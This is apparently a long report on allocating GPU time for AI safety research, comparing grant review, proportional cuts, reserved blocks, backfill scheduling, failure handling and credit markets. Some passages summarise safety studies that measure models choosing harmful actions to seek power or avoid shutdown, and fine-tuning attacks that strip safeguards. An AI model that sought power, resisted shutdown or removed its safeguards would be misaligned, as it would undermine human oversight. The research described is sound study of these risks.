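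That route may now be closed. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Compute Cluster* listed 80 A100s, down from 256 in September 2025, and invited no new outside applications. The page may be out of date, since most of the papers on it are from 2023 and 2024. Neither the page nor CAIS's older application form gives scoring criteria or a success rate.

In its 2026 call, Schmidt Sciences let applicants ask for money to buy computing or for access to its own GPUs. It offered grants of up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in another, for one to three years. Staff and outside reviewers consider how well a proposal fits the research agenda, its rigor, its potential impact, its feasibility, the team's expertise and its cost-effectiveness. They apply a higher standard to the larger grants, which Schmidt most wants to make. Because the same reviewers consider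 salaries and computing together, they are less likely to award GPU time to a team with nobody to use it.

The AI Security Institute has published more about its selection process. Its Alignment Project, launched in July 2025 with governments, companies and charities, typically offered £50,000 to £1 million per project, plus cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services. Applicants first submitted an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and 200 on the budget, and listed up to five relevant publications or other outputs. Reviewers assessed relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability to deliver.

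The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications, of which 101 reached the second stage and 60 won funding. At most 7.5% of applications succeeded, but most unsuccessful applicants had written only about 1,200 words. The institute gave each shortlisted team a research sponsor, who had four weeks to help improve the full proposal. A panel without the sponsors then assessed the proposal, and each funder in the group could also apply its own criteria.

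The first round of judging was probably quick. The UK AI Security Institute's timetable allowed one week after the deadline to tell applicants whether they had made the shortlist, so the institute would have had to assess more than 160 applications per working day. This is plausible with many reviewers and many weak or irrelevant proposals, but it would leave little time to consider an unusual idea. The final decision was due eight to ten weeks after the deadline.

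### Light checks for small requests

A long review makes little sense for a small award. At two dollars per GPU-hour, a small project in the example uses $4,000 of computing and the pretraining run uses about $86,000. If a full proposal takes a researcher a week, at $2,500 in salary, it costs more than 60% of the value of the small project's GPU time but only about 3% of the large run's, not counting the cost of reviewers.

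ACCESS deals with this by asking researchers to justify larger requests more fully. In the first three of its four tiers, it awards credits, which researchers exchange for time on particular machines. The limits below come from ACCESS's *Use credits*.

| Tier | Credit limit | Proposal | When ACCESS decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 400,000 | An abstract | Usually within two weeks |
| Discover | 1,500,000 | One page | Usually within two weeks |
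| Accelerate | 3,000,000 | Three to five pages, which members of the review committee read | Usually within two weeks |
| Maximize | None (awarded as time on specific machines) | A full proposal, which the whole panel discusses | Twice a year |

In the three lower tiers, ACCESS releases up to half the credits at first and the other half after a progress report of at most three pages. This limits the damage from a poor decision, so the first check can be brief. The institution that runs each machine must also approve the exchange of credits, and can refuse if the work is unsuitable or the machine is full.

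The committee for larger requests consists of volunteers from universities, laboratories and companies, who serve for about three years. They may not review proposals from their own institutions, former students or recent collaborators. Applicants who think the committee has cut their request unfairly have four weeks to appeal.

ACCESS's *Announcements* (2025) reported that 90 projects in one round of the top tier received more than 4 million GPU-hours, along with a large amount of CPU time. The average project got 90% of its request, and ACCESS had room to award more. An equal split would give each project about 44,000 GPU-hours, roughly the size of the pretraining run, although some of the 90 probably used no GPUs. The 90% figure covers only projects that won awards, so it doesn't show how many proposals the panel rejected.

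Other public programs match the review to the size or purpose of the request. The US NAIRR Pilot's first call asked for a description of no more than three pages, which staff from the participating computing sites reviewed. Estimates of computing needs seem to be a common problem there, since a presentation for applicants includes sample estimates under common reasons for rejection (NAIRR Pilot, 2025). Britain's AI Research Resource keeps its entry route separate from its calls for larger projects.

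INCITE, which awards time on the US Department of Energy's largest supercomputers, shows how much review a very large request can involve. According to OLCF (2026), one of the computing centers in the program, its latest round drew 143 proposals requesting more than 141 million node-hours in total, an average of nearly a million each. International experts, with a separate panel for each discipline, spent four months reviewing the proposals. Each center also checked whether the projects were technically ready for its machines. For awards of this size, the expert review costs little compared with the computing.

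### Canada's scaled awards

Reviewers often approve more good work than a cluster can run. Canada's national competition deals with this by giving most applicants less than they asked for.

The Digital Research Alliance of Canada had 19,475 reference units of GPU capacity for the year that began in 2025. Applicants asked for 43,862 units, and the Alliance awarded 13,673, or 31% of the total request, up from 21% in 2024. Capacity had tripled since then, but requests had nearly doubled.

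The Alliance could have met only 44% of the requests even if it had awarded every GPU. It awarded 70% of its GPU capacity through the competition and left the rest for researchers to use through the open queue.

Volunteers score each new application for merit, and staff separately check its technical claims. For ordinary processors, an application needed a score of at least 2.1 out of 5 to receive anything. The average across all applications was 3.9, so the score probably affected the size of an award more often than it ruled one out. The Alliance then reduced each request according to its score and size. For GPUs, it also considered the technical justification, evidence of past GPU use, the research area and the size of the group. One of its stated principles is that all applicants should share the effects of a shortage.

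These cuts can be severe. A2I2's *Suresh Neethirajan Awarded National High-Performance Computing Allocation through DRAC* (2026) describes an award to a Dalhousie University project that uses AI to monitor dairy cattle and poultry. The project received 10 reference units for a year on the Narval cluster, equivalent to 2.5 A100s with 40 GB of memory each. Under the competition's rules, it must have asked for at least 25 units there, so it got at most 40% of its request.

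Scaling down requests gives applicants a reason to exaggerate. A researcher who needs 100 units and expects to receive 31% of her request has a reason to ask for about 320. If everyone does this, the percentages fall further, and honest applicants lose the most. Technical review and evidence of past use discourage exaggeration, but they haven't stopped it. The Alliance advises researchers to start using GPUs through the open queue before they apply, so they can base their requests on measurements.

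Canadian awards are only target shares, so a project that receives 31% of its request can sometimes use more than that when demand on the cluster is low. A cut would hurt more on a cluster where jobs stop when the award runs out.

### Full awards or equal cuts

A committee dividing the fortnight on the 256-GPU cluster could approve the pretraining run in full and then allocate time to the small projects in order of merit, or it could cut every request by the same percentage. The cluster has 86,016 GPU-hours available and the requests total 103,008, so an equal cut would give each project about 83.5% of its request.

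| | Full awards in order of merit | Equal cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 43,008 GPU-hours | 35,913 |
| Each of the 21 best small projects | 2,000 | 1,670 |
| Each of the other nine | 0 | 1,670 |
| Left over | 1,008 | 0 |

Most of the small projects could manage with an equal cut. A researcher who planned 20 runs of 100 GPU-hours each would have enough GPU time for 16 and could drop the four least interesting. With full awards, nine teams get nothing, and the committee has to distinguish the 21st-best project from the 22nd, which may be difficult.

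For the pretraining run, the effect of an equal cut depends on the experiment. If the researchers know about the cut in advance, they can train the same model on about 384 billion tokens instead of 460 billion, or train a model of 5.8 billion parameters on all the text. Either may be good enough for a study of training methods. But if they want to leave dangerous material out of the data and compare the result with an existing model trained on 460 billion tokens, they can't easily shorten the run. They would have trouble telling whether a difference came from the missing material or from less training.

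It is worse to discover the shortage partway through training. Researchers usually plan to make smaller updates to a model's parameters toward the end of training, which improves the final model. A run planned for 336 hours that stops after 281 misses much of that stage. The team would have used nearly 36,000 GPU-hours and might still lack the model it needed.

The committee could give the large run 60% of the GPU time it requested without displacing anyone, but granting the last 40% would mean giving up nine small projects. That is a good trade if the experiment is worth little without a finished model, and a poor one if a smaller model would answer the same question. Reading the proposal gives a reviewer information about this that fair-share software lacks.

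ACCESS's way of handling shortages would favor the small projects. Its panel recommends awards without considering how much time is available. If the recommended total far exceeds the available time, staff apply a formula that cuts large awards more than small ones and favors projects with National Science Foundation grants. If staff cut only the pretraining run, it would get 60% of its request, the same as under max-min fairness. An open queue would give that result without a committee reading 31 proposals.

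An operator could avoid some of these losses by asking each applicant to state the smallest award that would still be useful. If the pretraining team needs its full 43,008 GPU-hours but each small project can manage with 1,400, all 31 can go ahead. Applicants would have an incentive to overstate their minimum, so reviewers would need to check it as carefully as the request.

### Proposal time, delay and established applicants

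More applicants mean more proposals to write and read, including those that win nothing. The Canadian competition drew 366 applications in 2016 and 702 in 2025, and the current rules limit each to ten pages. If each application took one person a week to write, the 2025 applicants spent about 15 working years in total. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada valued the processor and GPU time it awarded at about C$62 million. At C$3,500 a week, the writing would have cost about C$2.5 million, or 4% of that value. This is a tolerable cost for awards that average tens of thousands of dollars, though the estimate excludes the time of more than 100 volunteer reviewers.

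The Alliance has tried to reduce this work. In 2024 it raised the minimum request, mainly to discourage applications, and the number of applications fell by 37, then rose by 32 the following year. Some award holders can also renew with a short progress report, which goes only to technical reviewers. Language models now make proposals much faster to draft, but this may create more work for reviewers if people apply more often.

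Delay is harder to excuse in a field that changes as quickly as AI. Canadian researchers had to apply by November 4, 2025, for awards that began the following April and last about a year. Anyone running experiments in March 2027 under one of those awards described them nearly 17 months earlier. According to SHARCNET's *Press Releases*, the next competition closed on November 3, 2026. A safety team that wants to study a newly released model can't wait that long, because the developer may have replaced it by then.

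Researchers who wait for a particular call also depend on the funder to repeat it. When the UK AI Security Institute announced its 60 awards, it said the next round would open in the summer. *The Alignment Project*, also from the institute, later listed applications as closed and described a similar program in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

Supporters of merit review reply that much of this delay comes from annual deadlines, which a program can abandon. ACCESS accepts requests for its three lower tiers at any time. For a fund launched in March 2025, the UK AI Security Institute promised to shortlist proposals within two to four weeks of submission. It then allowed about two weeks for applicants to develop the full application and up to four for a decision, so the whole process would take at most about ten weeks. The AI company Thinking Machines,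 whose *Safety Research Grants* offer researchers access to models for up to six months, asks for a one-page summary and team members' CVs and promises a review within a week of the deadline.

Under rolling review, a committee considers proposals as they arrive, so it can't compare them all and has to guess how many better ones will come later. If it grants too much GPU time in January, it will have none left in June. An operator can limit this problem by releasing a fixed amount of time each month, but the committee will then have to turn away good projects in a busy month.

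Merit review favors established researchers, and this is the most serious objection to it in AI safety, where some people work independently or for very small organizations. The Canadian competition is open only to faculty members, who must submit a CV, and past GPU use helps their case. The Alignment Project considered a team's track record and normally paid its grantees monthly in arrears, which is difficult for a group without savings. After the National Science Foundation introduced new research security rules in 2025, ACCESS stopped accepting anyone without an institution, so an independent safety researcher in the United States can't get even its smallest award.

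Some of these barriers have little to do with merit, and an operator could remove them without giving up review. Others are harder to avoid. A record of finished projects is evidence that a team can finish another, but a researcher who has never had GPU time can't build that record. INCITE responds by setting aside 10% of its time for researchers within ten years of their doctorates, according to OLCF. It made 14 such awards in the latest round. ACCESS lets graduate students lead projects in its two lowest tiers with guidance from an adviser, and a team can apply for a higher tier if its project outgrows the current one.

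Starter grants can also improve the review of large projects. If the operator of the 256-GPU cluster reserved 10% of the fortnight's GPU-hours for quick awards of 500 each, it could make 17 of them. A newcomer could use one to produce a first result. The pretraining team could use one to run its program on 128 GPUs for nearly four hours, long enough to measure whether it reaches 40% of peak speed or 30%, before the committee decides on the other 43,000 GPU-hours.

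## The case for reserving blocks for large training runs

A pretraining run may never start even if a committee awards it all the GPU-hours it requested, because it also needs 128 GPUs at once. Suppose the example cluster is full of small jobs that each hold one of its 32 nodes for a day, so a node comes free every 45 minutes on average. If the scheduler always gives that node to the next small job, there is rarely more than one free node, and the pretraining run needs 16.

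Supporters of reserved blocks want the operator to set nodes aside for large training runs. Their main argument is that researchers can answer some AI safety questions only by training models from scratch, no matter how many small experiments they run. In Slurm, a reservation specifies the nodes, the users or accounts that may run jobs on them, and the time period, according to SchedMD's *Advanced Resource Reservation Guide*.

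### What researchers have learned from pretraining

Anyone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it, and a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo the safeguards its developer added after training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested whether a safeguard would last longer if the model had never read the dangerous material. The researchers filtered out documents related to biological threats and trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The strictest filter dropped any document with at least two terms from a list of about 6,200, which removed about 8% of the main training text.

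The unfiltered model answered 43% of multiple-choice questions about this material correctly, compared with 34% to 37% for the filtered models and 25% for guessing. Scores on general knowledge barely changed. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the kind of text that had been filtered out, over ten times more than models with safeguards added after training. However, they could still use the information when a prompt supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker could keep fine-tuning for longer at little extra cost.

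Each run took about 15,600 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 H100s. On A100s at the same fraction of peak speed, one run would take about 50,000 GPU-hours, or 16 days on 128 GPUs, so the pretraining run in the example is a realistic size. The pretraining ran under a $476,000 computing contract, and the team thanked Prime Intellect, a computing company, for help with hardware faults. The team used GPUs donated by CoreWeave, another computing company, to develop the filters, and ran the fine-tuning attacks on Isambard.

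Geodesic Research, a group in Cambridge, used a similar setup to study whether models behave worse because their training text contains so much about AI systems behaving badly. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them harmful but useful to an AI seeking power or trying to avoid shutdown. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced this to 31%. Adding invented documents about AI systems that behave well, which made up about 1% of the training text, reduced it to 9%. On a second set of questions, which the documents were not written to cover, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

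Each of these models took about 20,000 GPU-hours, twice the maximum on UKRI's entry route, on a cluster of 256 GH200s. Tice and colleagues put the cost at $35,000 per model. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing provided access to Isambard. The team saved one full pretraining run by using the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* as a baseline. This kind of reuse is a fair argument for large runs, since a published model can serve many smaller projects that could never have trained it.

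Another result from the same study weakens the case for reserving blocks. The team trained the finished baseline on 1 billion more tokens, half of them from the invented documents. After the usual chatbot training, it chose the harmful action 15% of the time, compared with 13% for the model trained on such documents throughout and 35% for the baseline. The extra billion tokens would take fewer than 40 GPU-hours, or about five hours on one node. A small project could have done this through an open queue, although it would have needed somebody else's pretrained model, and the full-length run was still needed to show that the shorter method worked almost as well.

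These studies also didn't strictly need so many GPUs at once. Researchers add GPUs mainly to process more text at once, so a large block mostly makes training faster. A model that needs 20,000 GPU-hours would take about three days on 256 GPUs, 13 days on 64 and 104 days on eight. But a controlled comparison needs at least two models, and often more. Training four models one after another would take about two weeks on 256 GPUs and more than a year on eight, by which time the question might no longer matter. Even with large blocks, Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat their runs with different random starting points, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance.

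### How a scheduler assembles 128 GPUs

To reserve half of the example cluster, the operator and the scheduler go through these steps:

1. The operator chooses 16 nodes and a start time, and enters the reservation.
2. Jobs already running on those nodes continue. The scheduler starts a new job there only if its time limit will expire before the reservation begins.
3. As the running jobs end, the nodes empty. Operators call this draining. Short jobs can use some of the free GPUs in the meantime.
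4. At the start time, all 128 GPUs are free and the pretraining run begins.

Draining wastes GPU time whenever no job is short enough to fit. If the GPUs come free evenly over the draining period, each waits half of it on average:

GPU-hours lost = number of GPUs × draining time / 2

With 128 GPUs and 24 hours, the loss is 128 × 24 / 2 = 1,536 GPU-hours, or about 3.6% of the 43,008 that the pretraining run uses. The loss depends on how long other people's jobs last, not on the length of the reservation.

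| GPUs come free over | GPU-hours lost | Compared with a two-week run | Compared with a two-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 256 | 0.6% | 4% |
| 24 hours | 1,536 | 3.6% | 25% |
| 7 days | 10,752 | 25% | 175% |

An operator who plans to reserve large blocks should therefore keep ordinary time limits short and be reluctant to clear half the cluster for a run of a day or two. Letting the scheduler take whichever nodes come free first also reduces the loss. If all 32 nodes come free evenly over a day, the first 16 are free after 12 hours, and the loss falls to about 768 GPU-hours.

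Backfill reduces the loss further by starting short jobs on the waiting nodes. In an example from Adaptive Computing, which makes the Moab scheduler, four idle nodes are available for only one hour because they are reserved for another job after that. A job that needs no more than four nodes and one hour can run there without delaying anyone.

Backfill has two main forms. Under EASY backfill, named after a scheduler from Argonne National Laboratory, only the first job in the queue has a guaranteed start time, and any other job may start early if it doesn't delay that one. Under conservative backfill, every waiting job has a planned start time, and a job may start early only if it doesn't delay any job ahead of it.

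The difference between EASY and conservative backfill matters when more than one large job is waiting. Suppose 96 of the 256 GPUs are free and the other 160 will come free in ten hours. The pretraining run is first in the queue and needs 128 GPUs, another team's job is second and needs 128 GPUs for a day, and a third job needs 64 GPUs for 20 hours. Both large jobs could start in ten hours. Under EASY, the third job starts now because the pretraining run will still have enough GPUs, but the second job has to wait until hour 20. Conservative backfill would hold the third job back, leaving the 96 free GPUs idle for ten hours unless the queue also contained jobs short enough to finish in that time.

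Slurm's backfill is closer to the conservative form. It starts a job early only if this doesn't delay the expected start of any job with higher priority, according to SchedMD's *Scheduling Configuration Guide*. Those expected start times depend on the time limits researchers give their jobs and on how far ahead Slurm plans. In SchedMD's *Ticket 7207* (2019), an engineer advised a customer to make Slurm plan seven days ahead, to match the longest job the cluster allowed. With a shorter horizon, the plan can end before the longest jobs release their GPUs, so Slurm may keep starting small jobs on GPUs that a large one needs.

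### Favoring large jobs without a reservation

An operator can also help large jobs by moving them up the queue. Oak Ridge National Laboratory does this on Frontier, one of the world's largest supercomputers, because the Department of Energy requires that much of the machine's use come from very large jobs. The lab's *Frontier User Guide* describes a queue in which priority depends mainly on waiting time, with a bonus for size. A job that requests at least 5,645 nodes, about 60% of the machine, is treated as if it had waited eight days. One that requests 1,882 to 5,644 nodes gets a four-day head start. Smaller jobs get no bonus, and in the main queue those on fewer than 92 nodes must finish within two hours.

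The pretraining run would use half of the example cluster, so on the same scale it would get the four-day bonus. But Frontier's largest jobs can run for only 12 hours at a time. A two-week run there would be a chain of 28 jobs, each loading the previous one's checkpoint. The bonus would put each job ahead of any small job that had waited less than four days, so the gaps between jobs in the chain would probably be short unless other large projects were also waiting.

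OLCF grants reservations too, but recommends them only when researchers must have nodes at a particular time, such as for a live demonstration at a conference. It suggests a priority boost for researchers who just want their jobs to start sooner. OLCF charges a project for the whole reserved period, whether or not the project uses the nodes. If less than half of the reserved capacity is active for more than 30 minutes, OLCF cancels the reservation and returns the nodes to the queue.

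The INCITE program favors large-scale work earlier, when it chooses projects. According to INCITE (2026), it allocates up to 60% of the available time on Frontier and on Aurora, a similar machine at Argonne, and the directors of the two centers can award another 10% at their discretion. Under INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors*, a project should generally use about 20% or more of a machine's computing power, memory, network or storage, or need some feature that only these machines have. Large sets of loosely connected runs can also qualify. Awards are typically 500,000 to 2 million node-hours.

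Safety pretraining runs are tiny by this standard. The run in the example takes 5,376 node-hours on nodes with eight GPUs, about 1% of the smallest typical award, and INCITE may reject requests below 20% of the average as too small. A safety researcher who wanted time on Frontier would do better to ask for some of the directors' 10%. The operator of a safety cluster can still use INCITE's test of whether the project could be done on a less capable machine. For a pretraining run, this means asking what the researchers would lose by using 32 GPUs for eight weeks.

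### A reservation on the 256-GPU cluster

If the operator reserves 128 GPUs for the fortnight, the pretraining project gets its full request, and an even split of the rest gives each small project about 1,434 GPU-hours, or 72% of what it asked for.

The small projects also wait longer. Each can use eight GPUs, but only 16 projects can hold a full node at once. A researcher with a conference deadline in the first week could lose more than average.

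The reservation leaves the small projects 16,992 GPU-hours short. If they bring the same amount of new work in the following fortnight and nobody needs another block, the cluster will have 26,016 GPU-hours to spare, enough to clear the backlog in about nine days. On these figures, the operator could reserve half the cluster every other fortnight and still complete everything the small projects requested, a little late. The backlog would keep growing if the operator did this every fortnight, so it should decide how often to grant blocks as well as how large they can be.

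### Hardware failures

Because one failed GPU usually stops a whole training run, larger jobs suffer more interruptions. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) measured failures on two of Meta's research clusters, with about 16,000 and 8,000 A100s. Over 11 months and 4 million jobs, the larger cluster had 6.50 failures per 1,000 node-days of running time, and the smaller one had 2.34. The researchers suggest that heavier workloads may explain the higher rate.

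The pretraining run uses 16 nodes. At the higher failure rate, it would fail about once every 9.6 days and have about a 23% chance of getting through two weeks without a failure. At the lower rate, it would fail about once every 27 days and have about a 59% chance. A small project that runs on one node for 250 hours would have at least a 93% chance of finishing without a failure. Failure rates can also rise well above these averages. The rate on the larger cluster once reached about 17.5 failures per 1,000 node-days, when a 16-node job could expect a failure every three or four days.

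Without checkpoints, a failure on the tenth day would destroy about 30,000 GPU-hours of work. With hourly checkpoints, which Kokolis and colleagues found typical for larger jobs, a failure costs half an hour of training on average, or 64 GPU-hours on 128 GPUs, plus the time to restart. Saving too often is also wasteful if training pauses each time. A standard approximation for the best interval is:

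time between checkpoints = √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

If saving takes five minutes and failures come every 9.6 days, the best interval between saves is about six hours. If saving takes 30 seconds, the best interval is about two hours. With five-minute saves every six hours and ten minutes to restart after a failure, about 97% of the time would go to useful training, and the 336-hour run would take about 345 hours. A two-week reservation would end before the run finished, so the operator should add at least a day.

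The run also needs a replacement for the broken node. The operator could reserve a seventeenth node for the whole fortnight, which would use 2,688 GPU-hours, or give the run the next node that comes free in the open half of the cluster. If jobs there last a day, a node would come free about every 90 minutes.

A large job's failure can disrupt small projects on a cluster that uses preemption. On Meta's clusters, a restarted job with high priority can take GPUs from other jobs once those jobs have run for two hours. Kokolis and colleagues describe one 1,024-GPU job that failed and rejoined the queue 35 times, which caused 548 preemptions. A reservation avoids this disruption because the run's nodes remain set aside for it, but those nodes stay idle until somebody restarts the run.

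### Failed runs and padded requests

Software and data errors are probably a greater danger to a research project than hardware failures. On Meta's larger cluster, 24% of jobs ended because the program returned an error, compared with 0.1% that the scheduler attributed to a failed node. A program can also run for two weeks without an error and produce a useless model because someone prepared the data incorrectly. At OLCF, runs spoiled by such mistakes still count against the project's allocation. OLCF's *Best Practices 2025* rules out refunds, although the center can delay the loss of priority that normally follows when a project uses up its time.

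A pilot run catches many of these problems. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens would take about 270 GPU-hours on the example's A100s, less than 1% of the full run, and would test the code, the data and the checkpoints together. However, the pilot run might not test the hypothesis. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model until it could answer half of the questions on a public biology benchmark, because a filter's effect is hard to measure in a model that knows little biology. A small pilot model might score close to chance with or without the filter.

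Reserved blocks also give researchers a reason to make their projects look larger. On Frontier, a job that needs 1,800 nodes would gain four days of priority by requesting another 82. On a safety cluster, several teams could combine unrelated experiments into one proposal to qualify for a block. INCITE discourages such "umbrella proposals", in which the parts have no clear connection or don't need its machines' special capabilities. It also requires evidence of how well the actual program runs at scale, and applicants can get discretionary time to collect this evidence.

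The same test would work on the example cluster. The operator could ask the pretraining team to run its program for an hour each on 32, 64 and 128 GPUs and report how many tokens each run processes. If 128 GPUs are only 1.3 times as fast as 64, the team should get 64 for longer, because training the same model on 128 would use about 50% more GPU-hours. The test would not show whether a team is training a larger model than its research question requires. Only a reviewer who understands the research could judge that.

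### Releasing time in stages

An operator can release a large award in parts, as ACCESS does with its smaller ones. INCITE reviews its multiyear awards annually to check whether each project has met its milestones and is on track for the next ones. Applicants must list the node-hours each milestone will take, so reviewers can compare progress with the time used. A two-week training run needs the same checks within days, because it would finish long before an annual review.

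The operator could first release 10% of the pretraining run's time, about 4,300 GPU-hours or 34 hours of training. To get the rest, the team would have to show that the program is running at the expected speed, that it can restart from a checkpoint and that the model's errors are falling as they did in the pilot. If one large run in five has a serious fault, and the fault always shows up in this first stage, the average loss per run falls from about 8,600 GPU-hours to 860. Some faults would appear later, so the real saving would be smaller.

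Later checks can look at the research question itself. Tice and colleagues tested their models repeatedly during the last 50 billion tokens of training and found that the rate of harmful choices usually approached its final level early in that stage. A team that saw this could stop and give back the remaining time. But early results can also be misleading. One of the models Tice and colleagues tested became less likely to choose harmful actions for a while, even though its training text still included examples of AI systems behaving badly.

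The checks must not hold up the run. If 128 GPUs sit idle for a day until a committee meets, the cluster loses 3,072 GPU-hours, twice what it lost draining the nodes. The operator and the team should agree on the criteria beforehand, and training should continue while someone reviews the results. If the run in the example failed its first check, about 38,700 GPU-hours would return to the open queue, more than enough to complete all thirty small projects within the fortnight.

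## The case for tradable budgets and prices

A review panel can judge whether a project is worth running, but it can't know in March which week in May the researchers will most need their GPUs. Under a budget system, the operator gives each project credits and lets the researchers spend them now or save them for later. Some systems also let researchers lend or sell credits to other projects.

The main argument for budgets is that researchers know best how urgent their own jobs are. Asking them doesn't work because, as *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* points out, users who set their own priority have a strong reason to always choose the highest. With a limited budget, a researcher who spends extra credits to run a job today has fewer next month, so she will probably do it only if a delay would seriously set back her work. The operator can then tell from spending which jobs are urgent,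 without convening a panel.

This works better if the price can change. Suppose two labs share the 256-GPU cluster for two weeks. Lab A has a deadline in the first week and Lab B has one in the second, but each could use every GPU in both weeks. If both request all 256, a scheduler that counts only hours, such as Karma, gives each lab 128 GPUs in each week. Both labs would prefer A to have the whole cluster in the first week and B to have it in the second. *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme et al., 2026) proves that no scheme with a fixed price per hour can rule out losses of this kind.

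The labs could respond by asking for less GPU time in their quiet weeks, but this can leave GPUs idle. A lab with only a minor experiment to run may hold it back to save credits for a busy week, even when nobody else wants the GPUs. If the price fell close to zero in the quiet week, the lab would run the experiment.

### Fixed credits and price tiers

ACCESS, the US program described earlier, uses credits with fixed prices. Its *Credit Exchange and Calculator* shows how many hours a researcher's credits will buy on a chosen machine. The organization that runs each machine sets its exchange rate. On Jetstream2, a research cloud, an hour on one ordinary processor core costs one credit, or two if the machine has a GPU. According to *ACCESS allocation management*, notes for members of the Zwicky Transient Facility astronomy project, researchers can also turn unused time back into credits, which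 lets them move to another machine when their plans change. But the exchange rate doesn't rise when a machine is crowded, so its operator has to turn some requests down.

Other operators let researchers spend more of their allocation on a job to wait less. NCAR, a US center for atmospheric research, charges 1.5 times the regular rate for premium jobs and 0.7 times for economy jobs. A project with 2,000 GPU-hours could run about 1,333 hours of premium jobs or 2,857 hours of economy jobs. Empire AI charges double for its priority queue (Harrison, 2025, *Service units and allocations for Alpha+Beta*). NERSC charges double for premium jobs until a project has spent 20% of its allocation on them, and four times the regular rate after that, according to its *QOSes and Charges*. A team can use premium jobs before a deadline, but it would soon run out of GPU time if it did so all year.

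A few research clusters also change their prices over time. NERSC once halved the charge for its GPU nodes until the end of September to spread demand more evenly over the year, as Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Government Offers Nvidia A100 Nodes at 'Half Price'* reported. Stanford's Marlowe cluster charges real money, and Stanford Data Science's *Marlowe Recharge* lists a rate of $0.25 per GPU-hour for most of 2026. The rate may change with at least a month's notice if the cluster becomes over-allocated. Staff set these prices by hand and change them rarely, so the prices can't follow daily changes in demand.

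### Auctions for computer time

In an auction, users' bids set the price. The idea is almost as old as shared computers. *A futures market in computer time* (Sutherland, 1968) proposed an auction for time on a PDP-1, an early computer. Users learned over time how to bid well, according to *Decentralized Markets versus Central Control* (2011). Interest in such schemes soon faded. According to *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* (Shneidman, Ng and colleagues, 2005), this was because the schemes were complex and people who shared a machine in those days mostly cooperated.

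Google later tried auctions on a much larger scale. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2025; first appeared in 2009) describes six experimental auctions over several months. Google gave its engineering teams budgets to buy and sell long-term rights to processors, memory and disk space in particular clusters. Each team entered the bundle it wanted and the most it would pay. A program started with higher prices in crowded clusters, added up what the teams wanted, and raised the price of anything in short supply until no shortage remained. All winners paid the same price per unit.

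Most winning bids were for space in underused clusters, and most offers to sell came from teams in crowded ones. Some large teams sold their space in expensive clusters and moved. Others paid a large premium to stay, presumably because moving their software would have cost them more. A central planner would have had trouble telling these two groups apart. The teams also learned what to bid. Over the last three auctions, the median gap between a winning bid and the final price fell from 0.9% to 0.1%, although a few bids were still far off.

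Google now uses a faster market for the chips that train its AI models. Managers give each team a regular income of credits, and researchers rank their jobs by priority. Software bids for chips on their behalf, and about once a minute the system sets the price of each type of chip so that demand matches supply. For one popular type, Sivan and colleagues report that jobs occupied 93% of the chips in the market, compared with 75% in a conventional pool of similar size. Google didn't assign jobs to the two pools at random, and the market suits jobs that can tolerate interruptions, so some of this difference may come from the jobs. The clearest sign that researchers respond to prices came when Google added a new type of chip. Its price was low at first because few people's software ran on it, but researchers adapted their software without being told to, and the price rose nearly to that of a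 comparable older chip.

### A currency for food banks

A safety cluster that gives away GPU time has no customers or profits, so a market among nonprofits may be a better guide than Google. Feeding America distributes donated food to more than 200 regional food banks in the United States. Until 2005, it offered each truckload to the food bank at the front of a queue, which it ordered by local poverty and how much food each had already received. This was a kind of fair-share, but it didn't account for which foods each food bank needed. For example, the food bank in Idaho was offered potatoes when it already had a warehouse full of them.

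*How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes the replacement, which Prendergast helped design. Feeding America gives food banks shares, an artificial currency they can't exchange for money, in proportion to their need. Food banks submit sealed bids for truckloads twice each weekday, and the highest bidder pays what it bid. At midnight, Feeding America redistributes the shares spent that day, again in proportion to need. Food banks can save shares, bid jointly, and sell food they don't want. Smaller food banks can borrow shares without interest, but must use at least half of their later share income to repay them.

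The bids showed that a pound of cereal was worth about 49 pounds of fresh produce to the food banks. The old queue had counted all pounds equally. Food banks with plenty of food saved many of their shares, which lowered prices for the others.

Prendergast (2022) later estimated, in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, that the change raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year. Altmann, in *Choice by Design*, modeled bids from 2014 to 2017 and found a gain equivalent to 32.7% more food, with about 88% of food banks better off. Only 36% of that gain came from letting food banks show how much they wanted each load. Another 48% came from offering many loads at once instead of one at a time. A cluster operator could get some of the second benefit without any currency by publishing a calendar of open blocks of GPU time and considering all requests for them together.

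GPU time also varies less than food does. One hour on an A100 is much like another, so the gain from bidding would come mostly from better timing. Prendergast thinks the food market worked partly because new food arrives every day and food banks expect to be around for years, so they don't mind saving their shares. New GPU-hours also become available every day, but many research projects are short. A team with three months to use its GPU time, as on UKRI's entry route, has little reason to save.

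### Equal budgets on the 256-GPU cluster

Suppose the operator of the example cluster issues one credit for every GPU-hour, or 86,016 each fortnight, and divides them equally among the 31 projects. At a flat price of one credit per GPU-hour, each project can buy about 2,775 GPU-hours a fortnight. A small project buys the 2,000 it needs and saves the other 775 credits. The pretraining team would have to save for 15.5 fortnights, or about seven months, to buy enough GPU-hours for its run.

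The small teams could lend the pretraining team their spare credits, which come to about 23,200 a fortnight. With these and its own income, the pretraining team would have enough to train the model after two fortnights. But training would still take the same number of credits, and the team would owe about 37,500 of them. Repaying the loan would take all of its income for another 13.5 fortnights.

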